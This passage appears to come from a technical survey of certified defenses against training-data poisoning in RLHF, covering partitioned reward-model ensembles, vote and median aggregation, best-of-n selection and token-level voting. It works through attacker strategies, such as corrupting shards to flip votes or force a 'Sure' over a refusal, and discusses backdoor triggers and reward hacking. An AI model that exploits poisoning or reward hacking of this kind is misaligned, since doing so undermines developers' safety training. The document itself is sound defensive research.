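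With overlapping shards, one poisoned item corrupts $d$ members out of $kd$, the same fraction as with disjoint shards. The gain comes from the developer knowing how those $d$ members voted. When shards are disjoint, the attacker can always corrupt members that vote for the winner, and each one reduces the winner's margin by two votes. When they overlap, the members that share a piece may have voted differently, and corrupting one that already votes for the runner-up does not reduce that margin.

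Wang and colleagues illustrate this with six classifiers given a picture of a cat. Three vote for cat, and one each for dog, deer and bird. A single poisoned item can turn a cat vote into a dog vote and create a 2–2 tie. In a second case, each piece of the data goes to two of twelve classifiers, and six vote for cat and two for each of the others. If no two classifiers that share a piece both vote for cat, a poisoned item can remove at most one cat vote. Even if both corrupted classifiers then vote for dog, cat wins 5–4.

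The certificate follows from counting the damage piece by piece. For two responses, let $w_j$ be the number of members that train on piece $j$ and vote for the winner. Poisoning piece $j$ can reduce the margin by at most $2w_j$. The result therefore withstands $r$ changes if

$$\text{the sum of the } r \text{ largest values of } 2w_j \;\le\; n_w - n_\ell - t$$

where the votes are now those of all $kd$ members.

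With only two options, overlap can increase the radius only a little. Since each member uses the same number of pieces, the average $w_j$ is $d$ times the winner's vote share $p$, and the $r$ largest values must average at least that much. The radius can therefore be at most about $1/p$ times that of a disjoint vote with the same $k$ and $p$. For the 38–12 vote, overlap could raise the radius from 13 to 17 at best. A unanimous vote gains nothing, because every member the attacker corrupts was voting for the winner.

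The gains were also modest on images, where there are more options. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, the share of test images that the ensemble classified correctly and certified against 10 changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. On GTSRB with $k = 100$ and $d = 32$, the share certified against 15 changes rose from 30.2% to 35.0%. The CIFAR-10 ensemble needed 1,600 members instead of 50, each trained on as much data as before. This may be worthwhile for classifiers that train in minutes, but few developers would train 32 times as many reward models to gain a few percentage points.

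Overlapping shards don't automatically certify more predictions. Chen and colleagues create overlap by partitioning the whole dataset several times, each time with a different hash function. On the bank data, 40 members from two partitions certified about as many predictions as 20 members from one, because each inserted record reached two of the 40 members instead of one of the 20.

### Two rounds of voting

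A majority vote uses only each member's first choice. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) also uses the members' scores. In the first round, each member votes for the option it scores highest. The two options with the most votes go into a second round, where every member votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Members whose first choice was eliminated can then help decide between the finalists, which usually widens the margin.

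The certificate has to cover more kinds of attack than before. The attacker can switch second-round votes from the winner to the other finalist. They can also eliminate the winner in the first round, which requires two other options to overtake it, or replace the other finalist with a third option that would beat the winner in the second round. Rezaei and colleagues calculate how many changes each attack needs, and the smallest number sets the radius.

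Suppose 20 reward models choose among four responses, as they might in best-of-N training. Their first-round votes are 9 for A, 5 for B, 4 for C and 2 for D, and the tie-break favors A. Under an ordinary vote, A still wins if two members are corrupted, since they can at most produce a 7–7 tie with B, but three can make A lose. Now suppose A beats B by 14 to 6 in the second round, and would have beaten C by 13 to 7 and D by 15 to 5. A would still beat B in that round with four corrupted members. But four corrupted members can also move two first-round votes from A to B and two from A to C, leaving A with 5 votes, B with 7 and C with 6, so that A never reaches the second round. The radius is therefore 3, one more than for the ordinary vote.

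With only two responses, the run-off changes nothing, because both reach the second round and each member votes again with the same scores. A developer who uses the ensemble only to label pairs can skip the run-off.

The method uses only the scores that the members already compute, so it needs no extra training. On disjoint shards, it raised the certified share of test images by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST, 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, it beat Finite Aggregation with $d = 32$ for budgets of 15 changes or more, with a thirty-second of the training. For small budgets, the run-off sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary vote, because a member ranks two options less reliably when neither is its first choice.

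Rezaei and colleagues also tested training several models with different random seeds on each shard and averaging their scores to form one member. All the models in a member depend on the same shard, so the certificate still holds. On CIFAR-10, with 50 shards and 32 models per shard, this method and the run-off together certified 47.6% of test images against 20 changes. Finite Aggregation certified 19.9% with the same number of models. The run-off added at most 3.7 points on this dataset, so most of the gain came from better members. This is consistent with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which implies that voting over partitions is close to the best possible defense if the members learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

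### Certificates for many outputs at once

Each certificate so far covers one output and holds even if the attacker uses the whole budget to change it. An attacker who wants to change thousands of outputs must use a single set of poisoned comparisons for all of them, and the set that best reverses one vote may do little to another. A collective certificate uses this constraint to bound the number of outputs that one attack can change.

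Suppose five reward models vote on three pairs of responses, and each vote is 3–2. Members 1, 2 and 3 form the majority on the first pair, members 3, 4 and 5 on the second, and members 1, 4 and 5 on the third. Corrupting one member of a majority can reverse that result, so each result has a radius of 0. But no member belongs to all three majorities, so one corrupted member can reverse at most two results. The collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one result survives, but which results survive depends on the member the attacker corrupts.

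For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem. A yes-or-no variable for each member records whether the attacker has corrupted it, and the number of corrupted members cannot exceed the poison budget. A solver looks for the largest number of predictions the attacker could reverse, and subtracting it from the total gives the number guaranteed to survive. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Chen and colleagues therefore first discard predictions whose margins are too large for the attacker to overcome. They can also divide the test set into groups, solve each group separately and add up the worst cases. The resulting guarantee is valid but looser, because it assumes the attacker can corrupt different members for each group. With one prediction per group, it is the same as certifying each prediction individually.

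On the bank data, the collective certificate raised the number of predictions guaranteed to survive one corrupted shard out of 20 from 9,599 to 9,718, which cut the worst-case number of changed predictions by 30%, from 401 to 282. With five corrupted shards the reduction was only 5%, because the attacker has more combinations to choose from and can more easily find one that breaks most of the vulnerable predictions at once. On CIFAR-10 with 50 members and five corrupted shards, certifying predictions individually guaranteed 7,268 of them, while certifying them in groups guaranteed 7,854. Solving for the whole test set at once guaranteed only 7,428, because the solver ran out of time before it found a tight bound.

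*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* gives a similar collective certificate for models that predict a single token. For preference data, a collective certificate is most useful when a developer trains a policy on thousands of pairs labeled by an ensemble, because it bounds how many of those labels the attacker can have changed. It is much less useful for stopping one particular harmful response, because an attacker who cares only about that response can use the whole budget on it. In that case, the developer needs the individual radius of the vote that would block the response.

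## Combining reward scores and training a policy on them

A majority vote can settle which of two responses is better, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every response the policy writes. Votes on pairs can fail to supply one, because majorities can run in a circle. Suppose three reward models score three responses to the same prompt:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
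| Member 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose members 1 and 3 of a three-member ensemble prefer response A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each member ranks the responses consistently, but no set of scores for the three responses can reproduce the majority votes. The votes can conflict in this way even when they are certified. If 30 members split evenly among these three rankings, each vote would be 20–10, with a certified radius of 5.

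A developer can turn votes into a reward by fixing one response per prompt and taking the share of members that prefer the policy's new response to it. This share can't rank responses in a cycle, and $q$ corrupted members out of $k$ can change it by at most $q/k$. But twenty members allow only 21 values, and once all of them prefer the new response, improving it further doesn't increase the reward. Most work on reward ensembles therefore combines the scores themselves.

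### Giving the scores a common zero

The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the median and minimum of the ensemble members' scores are therefore meaningless if the members add different constants to their scores for a prompt.

Suppose member 1 gives responses A and B the scores 1 and 0, while members 2 and 3 each give them 0 and 1. The median is 0 for A and 1 for B, so it ranks B higher, as most members do. Now add 10 to both of member 2's scores and subtract 10 from both of member 3's. Every member still ranks the responses the same way, but A's scores are now 1, 10 and −10, with a median of 1, and B's are 0, 11 and −9, with a median of 0. The median is now always member 1's score, and the minimum is always member 3's, however the other members rank the responses. The constants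 don't affect how the mean ranks the responses, because they shift the mean of every response to the prompt by the same amount.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero by adding a small penalty to each member's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[(r_\theta(x,y^+) + r_\theta(x,y^-))^2\big]$$

The penalty pushes the two scores in each pair toward an average of zero, so a pair scored 10.1 and 9.9 moves toward 0.1 and −0.1. It applies only to the training pairs, and the constants may diverge again on unfamiliar prompts.

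Another way is to subtract each member's score for a fixed reference response from its scores for other responses to the same prompt. This cancels the constant exactly on every prompt. The reference response has to come from a model that never trained on the comparisons, since otherwise the poisoned data could shift every member's zero point at once.

### How far corrupted members can move a score

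When a hash assigns each comparison to one of several disjoint shards, each poisoned comparison can corrupt at most one ensemble member, so the number of corrupted members $q$ is at most the poison budget. A certificate must hold even if the attacker chooses the scores that corrupted members return.

Under that assumption the mean gives no protection. A corrupted member that changes its score by $\Delta$ moves the mean by $\Delta/k$, and nothing limits $\Delta$. If the developer first clips every score to the range $[-B, B]$, each corrupted member can change its score by at most $2B$, and the mean moves by at most

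$$\frac{2Bq}{k}$$

The median limits the damage without any clipping, provided that fewer than half the members are corrupted. Take an odd number of members, sort their clean scores as $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(k)}$, and let $m = (k+1)/2$ be the middle position. Then the median after the attack satisfies

$$s_{(m-q)} \;\le\; \text{median} \;\le\; s_{(m+q)}$$

For the upper limit, at least $m+q$ clean scores are no larger than $s_{(m+q)}$. The attacker can replace at most $q$ of them, so at least $m$ remain. These are a majority, so the median can't exceed $s_{(m+q)}$. The same argument with the order of the scores reversed gives the lower limit.

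Suppose nine members give a response the clean scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.0, and the attacker corrupts two. The clean median is 1.0, and the corrupted median must stay between the third and seventh clean scores, in $[0.6, 1.3]$. The attacker can raise it to 1.3 by replacing the two lowest scores with very high ones, or lower it to 0.6 by replacing the two highest with very low ones. Conversely, if at most two members are corrupted, a developer who sees only the possibly poisoned scores knows that the clean median lies between the third and seventh of them.

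| Rule | Clean value | Lowest value with two corrupted members | Highest value with two corrupted members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | no limit | no limit |
| Mean of scores clipped to $[-2, 2]$ | 1.0 | 0.18 | 1.37 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | no limit | 0.6 |

If the ensemble's reward is the minimum of its members' scores, one corrupted member can lower a response's reward by scoring it at −100, but it can't raise the reward above the lowest score among the other members. This seems like the right tradeoff for safety, since a harmful response keeps a low reward as long as one uncorrupted member gives it a low score.

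Taking the minimum score across ensemble members does not protect a policy trained on the result, because training responds to differences in reward. A member trained on one corrupted shard can give −100 to every response except the one the attacker wants. The minimum for all the others drops to −100, while the attacker's response keeps the lowest score given by the uncorrupted members, say 0.2, so the policy learns to produce it. Clipping the scores narrows this gap but does not remove it.

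The median also has a weakness, because its interval widens as the members' scores spread apart. Suppose all nine members score a second response exactly 0.2 below the first. A vote between the two would be 9–0, and the vote theorem gives it a radius of 4. But if the two members with the highest scores are corrupted and give the first response −100 and the second 100, the first response's median falls to 0.6 while the second's stays at 0.8. The median then picks the response that all nine members ranked lower before the corruption. Subtracting each member's score for a reference response helps. If the reference happens to be the second response, every clean member gives the first a score of 0.2 after the subtraction, and four corrupted members can't move the median.

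### One reward estimate per annotator

If each shard holds the comparisons of a single annotator, the median protects against dishonest annotators. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies $k$ annotators who each label $n$ fixed pairs. Annotators have different tastes, and any of them may label as though they had some other taste to bring the final policy closer to what they want. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by doing this, whatever the others report.

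Averaging fails that test. Suppose annotator 1 values only the first of two features and annotator 2 only the second. Response a has $\tfrac12$ of each feature, and response b has $\tfrac34$ of the first and none of the second. With honest labels, the average reward is 0.5 for a and 0.375 for b, so a wins. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's average falls to 0.25 and b wins, which raises annotator 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under an earlier method, which maximizes a cautious estimate of the average, one strategic annotator among $k$ can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

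Pessimistic Median of MLEs assumes that each annotator's reward is linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \langle\theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, with a known list $\phi$ of $d$ features. For each annotator, it computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of $\theta$, the parameter vector that makes the annotator's recorded choices most probable. It surrounds this estimate with a region that contains the vector for the annotator's reported preferences with high probability and shrinks as the annotator labels more pairs. For every way of choosing one vector from each region, the method takes the median of each feature's weight across annotators. It then picks the policy whose worst-case reward over all these medians is highest.

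The guarantee also assumes that the average features a policy can achieve form a box, so a policy can have more of any feature without giving up another. The best policy then sets each feature independently, according to the sign of its median weight, and an annotator who lies about one feature can't gain on another. Lying about a feature's weight can't help on that feature either, because a false report leaves the median unchanged or moves it away from the annotator's true value.

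With probability at least $1-\delta$, the most that annotator $i$ can gain by lying is

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ measures how well the annotator's pairs cover everything that any policy might do. The pairs determine $\kappa_i$ and the labels don't affect it, so an annotator who only picks winners can't manipulate it. If everyone labels honestly, the learned policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

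$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C_2\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \kappa_i^*$$

where $\kappa_i^*$ is the same kind of coverage measure for the best policy alone. The left-hand term arises because the method uses the median while the goal is the average, and it shrinks as annotators join. The right-hand term is estimation error, and the median multiplies it by $k$. Doubling the number of annotators therefore requires four times as many labels from each of them to keep that term constant.

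Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that nothing comparable is possible without the box assumption. In the worst case, any strictly strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best policy's average reward, however much data it has. They translate the problem into an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options, and either kind of rule can be very bad for everybody else.

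Language models probably don't satisfy the box assumption, since an answer can't be both brief and exhaustive. Unlike a certificate, the guarantee limits only what an annotator gains by lying, and a saboteur who actually prefers harmful answers has no need to lie. The median restrains the saboteur by keeping each feature's weight between clean order statistics, as it does for scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave nonlinear reward functions, including every neural reward model, to future work.

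### From scores to a trained policy

Suppose the aggregation rule guarantees that an attack moves the reward of every response by at most $e$. The RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the reference policy with weight $\beta$, has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every reward changes by at most $e$, each numerator changes by a factor between $\exp(-e/\beta)$ and $\exp(e/\beta)$, and so does $Z(x)$. In the worst case the numerator rises while $Z(x)$ falls, so the probability of any response changes by a factor of at most

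$$\exp\left(\frac{2e}{\beta}\right)$$

The same limit applies to the odds of any group of responses, such as all the harmful ones.

The formula is correct but often useless, because developers choose small values of $\beta$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained policies with penalties from 0.01 to 0.2 in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The table shows the limit for $e = 0.4$, which is how far the median in the nine-member example can fall. It also shows the largest $e$ that keeps the factor at 2 or less.

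| $\beta$ | Largest factor when rewards move by 0.4 | Largest $e$ for a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | about 3,000 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | more than $10^{34}$ | 0.0035 |

A reward gap of 0.069 corresponds to a 51.7% preference under the Bradley-Terry model, so the corrupted members would need to have almost no effect on the scores. The limit can still be informative for very rare outputs. If the clean policy writes a harmful response once in a million attempts, then at $\beta = 0.2$ the optimal policy under the poisoned reward writes it at most about 55 times in a million. At $\beta = 0.01$ the limit is a probability above 1, which makes it uninformative.

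The other difficulty is that $e$ must hold for every possible response, including those unlike any in the comparisons. Members disagree most about those, and the median's interval is widest there. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this disagreement with reward models trained on identical data. The models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their rankings of the policy's outputs agreed less as reinforcement learning proceeded, especially when the penalty on drift was weak. A developer can compute the median's interval for responses the policy has written, but can't search all possible texts for the widest one.

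The clipped mean doesn't have this difficulty, because $e = 2Bq/k$ holds for every text whether or not the members agree. Rewards in a range of width $2B$ can raise the log-odds of a group of responses by at most $2B/\beta$ compared with the reference policy. The attacker can shift those log-odds by at most $2e/\beta$, which is a fraction $2q/k$ of that maximum however the scores are scaled. Corrupting 2 members out of 20 allows up to a fifth of the maximum shift, and corrupting half allows all of it. Where the members agree closely, the median gives a tighter bound.

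These results describe the optimal policy for the objective, but real training stops before reaching it. PPO takes a limited number of steps, so the policy usually ends up closer to the reference policy than the optimum is, and a poisoned reward has less effect than the formula allows. However, no theorem covers the training process itself. A slightly different reward early in training changes which responses the policy samples next, so runs with and without that difference can diverge in ways that $e$ doesn't limit.

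### Certified best-of-n selection

Best-of-$n$ selection avoids most of these problems. The developer samples $n$ candidate responses from the reference policy, each reward model votes for the candidate it scores highest, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The vote certificate applies directly, with $n$ options instead of two. Each model compares only its own scores for one prompt, so the models' scores don't need a common zero. Since each model casts one vote, the results can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

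The certificate requires the candidate responses to be the same with and without the attack. They are if a model that was not trained on the preference data generates them with fixed random seeds, using prompts from outside that data. If the policy generating the candidates has already trained on the comparisons, the poison can change the candidates, and a stable vote among them does not show that the attack had no effect. For the same reason, the certificate does not cover the common practice of repeating the process with the newly trained policy generating the candidates, unless the previous round's result was provably unchanged by the attack.

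Small radii may be common because near-identical candidates split the vote. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models whose starting models differed only in pretraining seed chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. If the members of a partitioned ensemble disagreed as often, the winner would average at most about 70% of the votes and often get far less. Using fewer candidates or the run-off vote would widen the margins, but using fewer candidates would also weaken selection.

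One way to use the certified selection is to select at response time, so that each answer a user sees has its own radius. The developer can return the winner if its radius is at least $q$ and otherwise return a fallback, such as the first candidate or a refusal. If an attacker stays within a poison budget of $q$, any winner the system returns under this rule would also have won the clean vote. The attacker can therefore only make the system switch between the clean winner and the fallback.

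The other way is to train a new policy on the winning answers, which takes less compute once the policy is in use but is harder to certify. Suppose the developer selects answers for 10,000 prompts and 9,200 of the selections have a radius of at least 3. An attack with a budget of 3 can then change at most 800 training examples. If it could change none, deterministic training would produce the same policy with or without the attack, but this argument fails if even one example changes.

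Even if the developer discards the 800 weak selections, the two runs can still produce different training sets, because the poison affects the radii as well as the winners. A prompt kept in one run may fall below the threshold in the other. With the fallback rule, though, every training example is either the clean winner or the fallback, so the attacker can't insert text of their choosing.

Best-of-n also has a limit that holds even when the attacker controls every reward model. It can only return a response that appears among the candidates, so it multiplies the probability of any kind of response by at most $n$. If the reference policy gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 gives one at most 16 times in 1,000. The limit for reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.2$ in the table above was a factor of 55. For small poison budgets, the best-of-n limit is looser than a certificate,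 but it needs no assumption about the ensemble members. Best-of-n also can't move the policy far when the reward is good, because its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates.

### Experiments with same-data ensembles

Most experiments on reward ensembles concern reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. The main ones date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far smaller than today's. They show how the aggregation rules behave when ensemble members err by accident, but an attacker can also cause other kinds of errors.

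Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds, and used them to tune a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. They used a much larger reward model to label the comparisons and treated its scores as the true reward. They compared the mean of the five scores, the minimum (which they call worst-case optimization) and an uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. In one setting they also mislabeled 25% of the comparisons at random.

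With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final true score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% on clean labels and about 75% on noisy ones. On noisy labels the mean still overoptimized, meaning that the true score fell while the ensemble's score kept rising, but the two cautious rules did not. With PPO, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization with a drift penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed 0.2. The smaller penalty weakens the certified guarantee, however, because it makes the exponent in the policy bound 20 times larger.

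Random mislabeling is a much weaker threat than poisoning. If 25% of labels flip at random, a response that people prefer 90% of the time appears to win 70% of the time. Most labels still favor that response, so a reward model with enough data still ranks the two responses correctly. An attacker instead concentrates the flips, as Rando and Tramèr did on the comparisons that contained their trigger.

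As with the minimum, one corrupted member can lower an uncertainty-weighted score much more than it can raise it. It can lower the score as far as the attacker likes by increasing the variance, and so the penalty, but it can raise the score by at most $1/(4\lambda(k-1))$ above what the response would get if that member matched the average of the others. This bound is 0.125 for five members and the $\lambda = 0.5$ that Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n. An attacker can still promote a response by lowering the scores of all the others, as with the minimum.

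Coste and colleagues trained every ensemble member on all the data, reasoning that members trained on less have a higher validation loss and perform worse. Their results therefore don't show whether cautious rules for combining scores still help when each member is trained on only one shard.

Eisenstein and colleagues examined errors that ensemble members share. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each on the same task data. They used the reward models for best-of-n selection of summaries, and a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with those of the untuned policy. Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds won 90% of these comparisons, ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed won 87.3%, and single reward models won 85.3% on average. Combining scores by mean, median or mean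 minus standard deviation gave similar results, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

Reinforcement learning still produced responses that every member overrated. On a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data but about half of the outputs after tuning, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. On a summarization task, summaries became twice as long. When the goal was factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries that left out the numbers. The ensembles did not detect these errors because their members had all extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

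A backdoor in a common starting model would be a shared error of this kind. The experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues suggests that starting the ensemble members from different pretrained models would be a partial remedy. Voting would suit such an ensemble better than taking the median score, because unrelated models would rarely score on the same scale. They ran no poisoning attack, so they did not measure how much this would help against an actual backdoor.

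Reward models can also be combined by averaging their weights. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. This works because models that share a starting point tend to stay in a region of parameter space where the average of two models is about as accurate as either. A policy trained on the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model.

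Ramé and colleagues also swapped 25% of the labels. The parameter-averaged model memorized fewer of the swapped labels than an ensemble that averages scores, and it did better on summaries from unfamiliar sources. They explain this with a simplified linear model. If each training run learns a given feature with probability $p$, averaging scores gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$, and averaging parameters gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. With parameter averaging, a feature that 90% of the runs learn gets a weight of 0.81, and one that 20% learn gets 0.04. Memorized noise differs from run to run, so averaging the parameters mostly cancels it.

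By the same argument, a consistent trigger would survive parameter averaging. If every member's data contains the poison, every run is likely to learn the trigger, so $p$ is close to 1 and squaring it changes almost nothing. If the members were instead trained on disjoint shards, then by this argument a trigger learned by only 2 of 20 members would get a weight of 0.01 after parameter averaging, compared with 0.1 after score averaging. But Ramé and colleagues trained every member on the full dataset. Their method also has no certificate, because a single corrupted member can have any parameters and change the average, and averaging the parameters leaves no separate votes to count.

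*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that resembles partitioning. The reward model has five output heads on one shared 8-billion-parameter network, and each training comparison goes to one randomly chosen head. Each head returns a mean score and a standard deviation. The policy trains on a blend of the minimum score and the score from the most confident head.

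After 800 steps, training on the blended reward gave accuracy about 2% higher than standard training across a range of benchmarks. Training on the minimum score beat training on the maximum in 12 of 16 benchmarks. When Yan and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers, taking the minimum damaged the policy less than using one random score. They attribute this to the minimum narrowing the range of rewards, since a constant reward leaves the policy unchanged.

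The random assignment doesn't isolate the poison, because every comparison updates the shared network, and a preliminary stage trains that network on the whole dataset with a single head. Using the most confident head for part of the reward is also risky under attack, because a corrupted head that outputs a tiny standard deviation supplies that part for every response.

Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that use less memory or computing time. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model made of several specialized experts, surveys designs with many small heads on one network, ensembles of lightweight adapters, parameter averaging, and mixtures of experts in which a gate chooses which experts score each prompt. These designs save resources by sharing components, but a single poisoned comparison can affect every score through any shared component trained on all the comparisons. The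 2026 work on certifying preference-tuned text generation returned to disjoint shards and trained a separate DPO policy on each, so it had no reward scores to combine.

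## Voting among policies trained on separate shards

Policies trained on separate shards can vote directly on the next action, without using scores. The first poisoning certificates for such votes covered video games and a driving simulator, where a policy chooses from a few actions at each step.

### Votes on actions in games

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recordings of earlier play, called trajectories, and can't try out actions during training. Each trajectory lists the states that came up, the action taken in each and the reward that followed. The attacker can add, delete or rewrite whole trajectories.

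The defense follows the scheme Levine and Feizi devised for images. One policy trains on each shard of trajectories, and the policies vote on the action in every state, so each decision has its own certified radius. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, no matter how many of its steps the attacker falsifies.

The radius varies a lot between states. The policies agree in most states but split in a few, which Wu and colleagues call bottleneck states, and an attacker may need to change the vote only in those. In Pong, one bad move as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the round. Wu and colleagues propose adding up the votes from the last few states, because in some games the right action stays the same for a while.

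In the worked example, six policies split 3–3 in the current state, so the radius is 0. Over the last seven states, the vote is 36–6. Each corrupted policy can switch at most seven votes, which shrinks the margin by up to 14. Two corrupted policies therefore leave a lead of at least 2, and the radius is 2. Another rule uses the window with the widest average margin. Its radius here is only 1, because the attacker can also influence which window is chosen.

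In tests with 50 shards, adding up votes over neighboring time steps raised the radii in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. In Breakout and the driving simulator, where the right action changes more abruptly, the plain vote was often better. Neighboring words in a sentence are rarely the same, so adding up votes across them has no obvious use in text.

A certificate for each decision doesn't bound the result of a whole game, because one changed action leads to a different state, where the policies vote again. Wu and colleagues therefore search through the possible games. In each state, they compute every action that an attacker with a given budget could make win, follow each of those actions to the next state, and repeat. The resulting tree covers every game the poisoned ensemble could play, and the lowest total reward on any branch is a guaranteed minimum. The search requires an environment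 in which the same action always has the same effect, and in the worst case the number of states grows exponentially.

### Why text is harder

Generating an answer with a language model has the same structure as playing a game. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and adding the same token to the same text always gives the same result. In principle the search would work unchanged, but the tree is too large. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and an attacker who can make one token with no votes win can usually make any other token with no votes win. With 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens.

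The votes on a clean answer also don't show what the ensemble would write once an attack changes a word. Suppose the ensemble would have begun with "Sorry" and the attack makes it begin with "Sure". The members then vote on the word after "Sure", so their votes on the word after "Sorry" are irrelevant.

Voting on whole answers avoids this dependence but is unlikely to produce the clear lead that a certificate requires. Twenty policies asked the same question will probably write 20 different answers, each with one vote.

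A 2026 framework for certified text generation deals with these problems by narrowing what it certifies. It defines two properties for a given prompt and poison budget. Stability means that no attack within the budget changes the output. Validity means that no such attack makes the ensemble produce a specified harmful output, although the output may change in other ways. Someone running a chat model may not care whether a refusal begins with "Sorry" or "I", as long as it doesn't become "Sure, here's how".

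### Forcing one particular token

Suppose 20 members vote on the first token of an answer, and "Sorry" gets 11 votes, "I" gets 6, "The" gets 2 and "Sure" gets 1. An attacker must corrupt three members to change the winning token. Moving two votes from "Sorry" to "I" leaves "Sorry" ahead 9–8, but moving three puts "I" ahead 9–8.

Forcing "Sure" is harder, because it has to overtake both leading tokens. Let $n_a$ be the votes for token $a$, let $t$ be the attacker's target, and suppose the target loses ties. With $r$ corrupted members, the target has at most $n_t + r$ votes, so every rival must end up with at most $n_t + r - 1$. A corrupted member takes one vote away from one rival. The attack can therefore succeed exactly when the votes that the rivals have to lose number at most $r$, and the smallest successful attack has size

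$$r_t = \min\Big\{\, r : \sum_{a \neq t} \max\big(n_a - (n_t + r - 1),\, 0\big) \le r \,\Big\}$$

Before any corruption, "Sorry" has 11 votes, "I" has 6 and "Sure" has 1. Corrupting five members raises "Sure" to 6 votes, so it wins only if each rival has at most 5. "Sorry" would have to lose 6 votes and "I" would have to lose 1, but five corrupted members can remove only 5 votes in total. Corrupting six members raises "Sure" to 7 votes, so each rival can keep 6. "Sorry" then has to lose 5 votes and "I" none, so six members are enough. If "Sure" won ties, five would be enough.

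| Token the attacker wants | Clean votes | Corrupted members needed |
|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | 3 |
| The | 2 | 5 |
| Sure | 1 | 6 |
| Any token without votes | 0 | 7 |

Wu and colleagues had already proved the same condition for game actions, where it determines which branches their search has to follow. The text framework's method is called Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA). TPA follows the attacker's best strategy, which lowers the leading token's vote count to that of the second, then lowers both to that of the third, and gives every removed vote to the target. In this framework, "radius" means the size of the smallest successful attack, which is one more than the largest budget the output withstands.

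Validity helps most when the members split among harmless tokens. If 10 members vote for "Sorry" and 10 for "I", an attacker can change the output by corrupting one member, but must corrupt 8 to force "Sure", which no member voted for. In general, if $S$ members divide evenly among $m$ harmless tokens, the attacker must corrupt $(S+m)/(m+1)$ of them, rounded up, to force a token with no votes. With 20 members, that is 11 for a unanimous vote, 8 for a two-way split and 5 for a four-way split.

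A developer can forbid a list of openings by computing the number for each token on the list and taking the smallest. Most of these tokens will get no votes and therefore have almost the same number, so a longer list reduces protection only slightly.

### From a token to an answer

The ensemble writes text by voting on one token at a time. After each vote, it adds the winning token to the text, and every member continues from there, including those that voted for a different token.

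The certificate for the first $L$ tokens is the smallest of the $L$ individual certificates. If the attacker's budget is within the first token's certificate, the first token doesn't change. The second vote then starts from the same text as in the clean run, so the uncorrupted members vote as before, and the argument repeats for each later token. The attacker doesn't have to split the budget across tokens, because a corrupted member stays corrupted for the whole answer.

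Suppose the first five tokens withstand budgets of 9, 4, 6, 2 and 8. An attacker with a budget of 2 cannot change any of them. Against a budget of 4, only the first three are guaranteed. The attacker may change the fourth token, and the fifth token's guarantee holds only if the fourth is unchanged.

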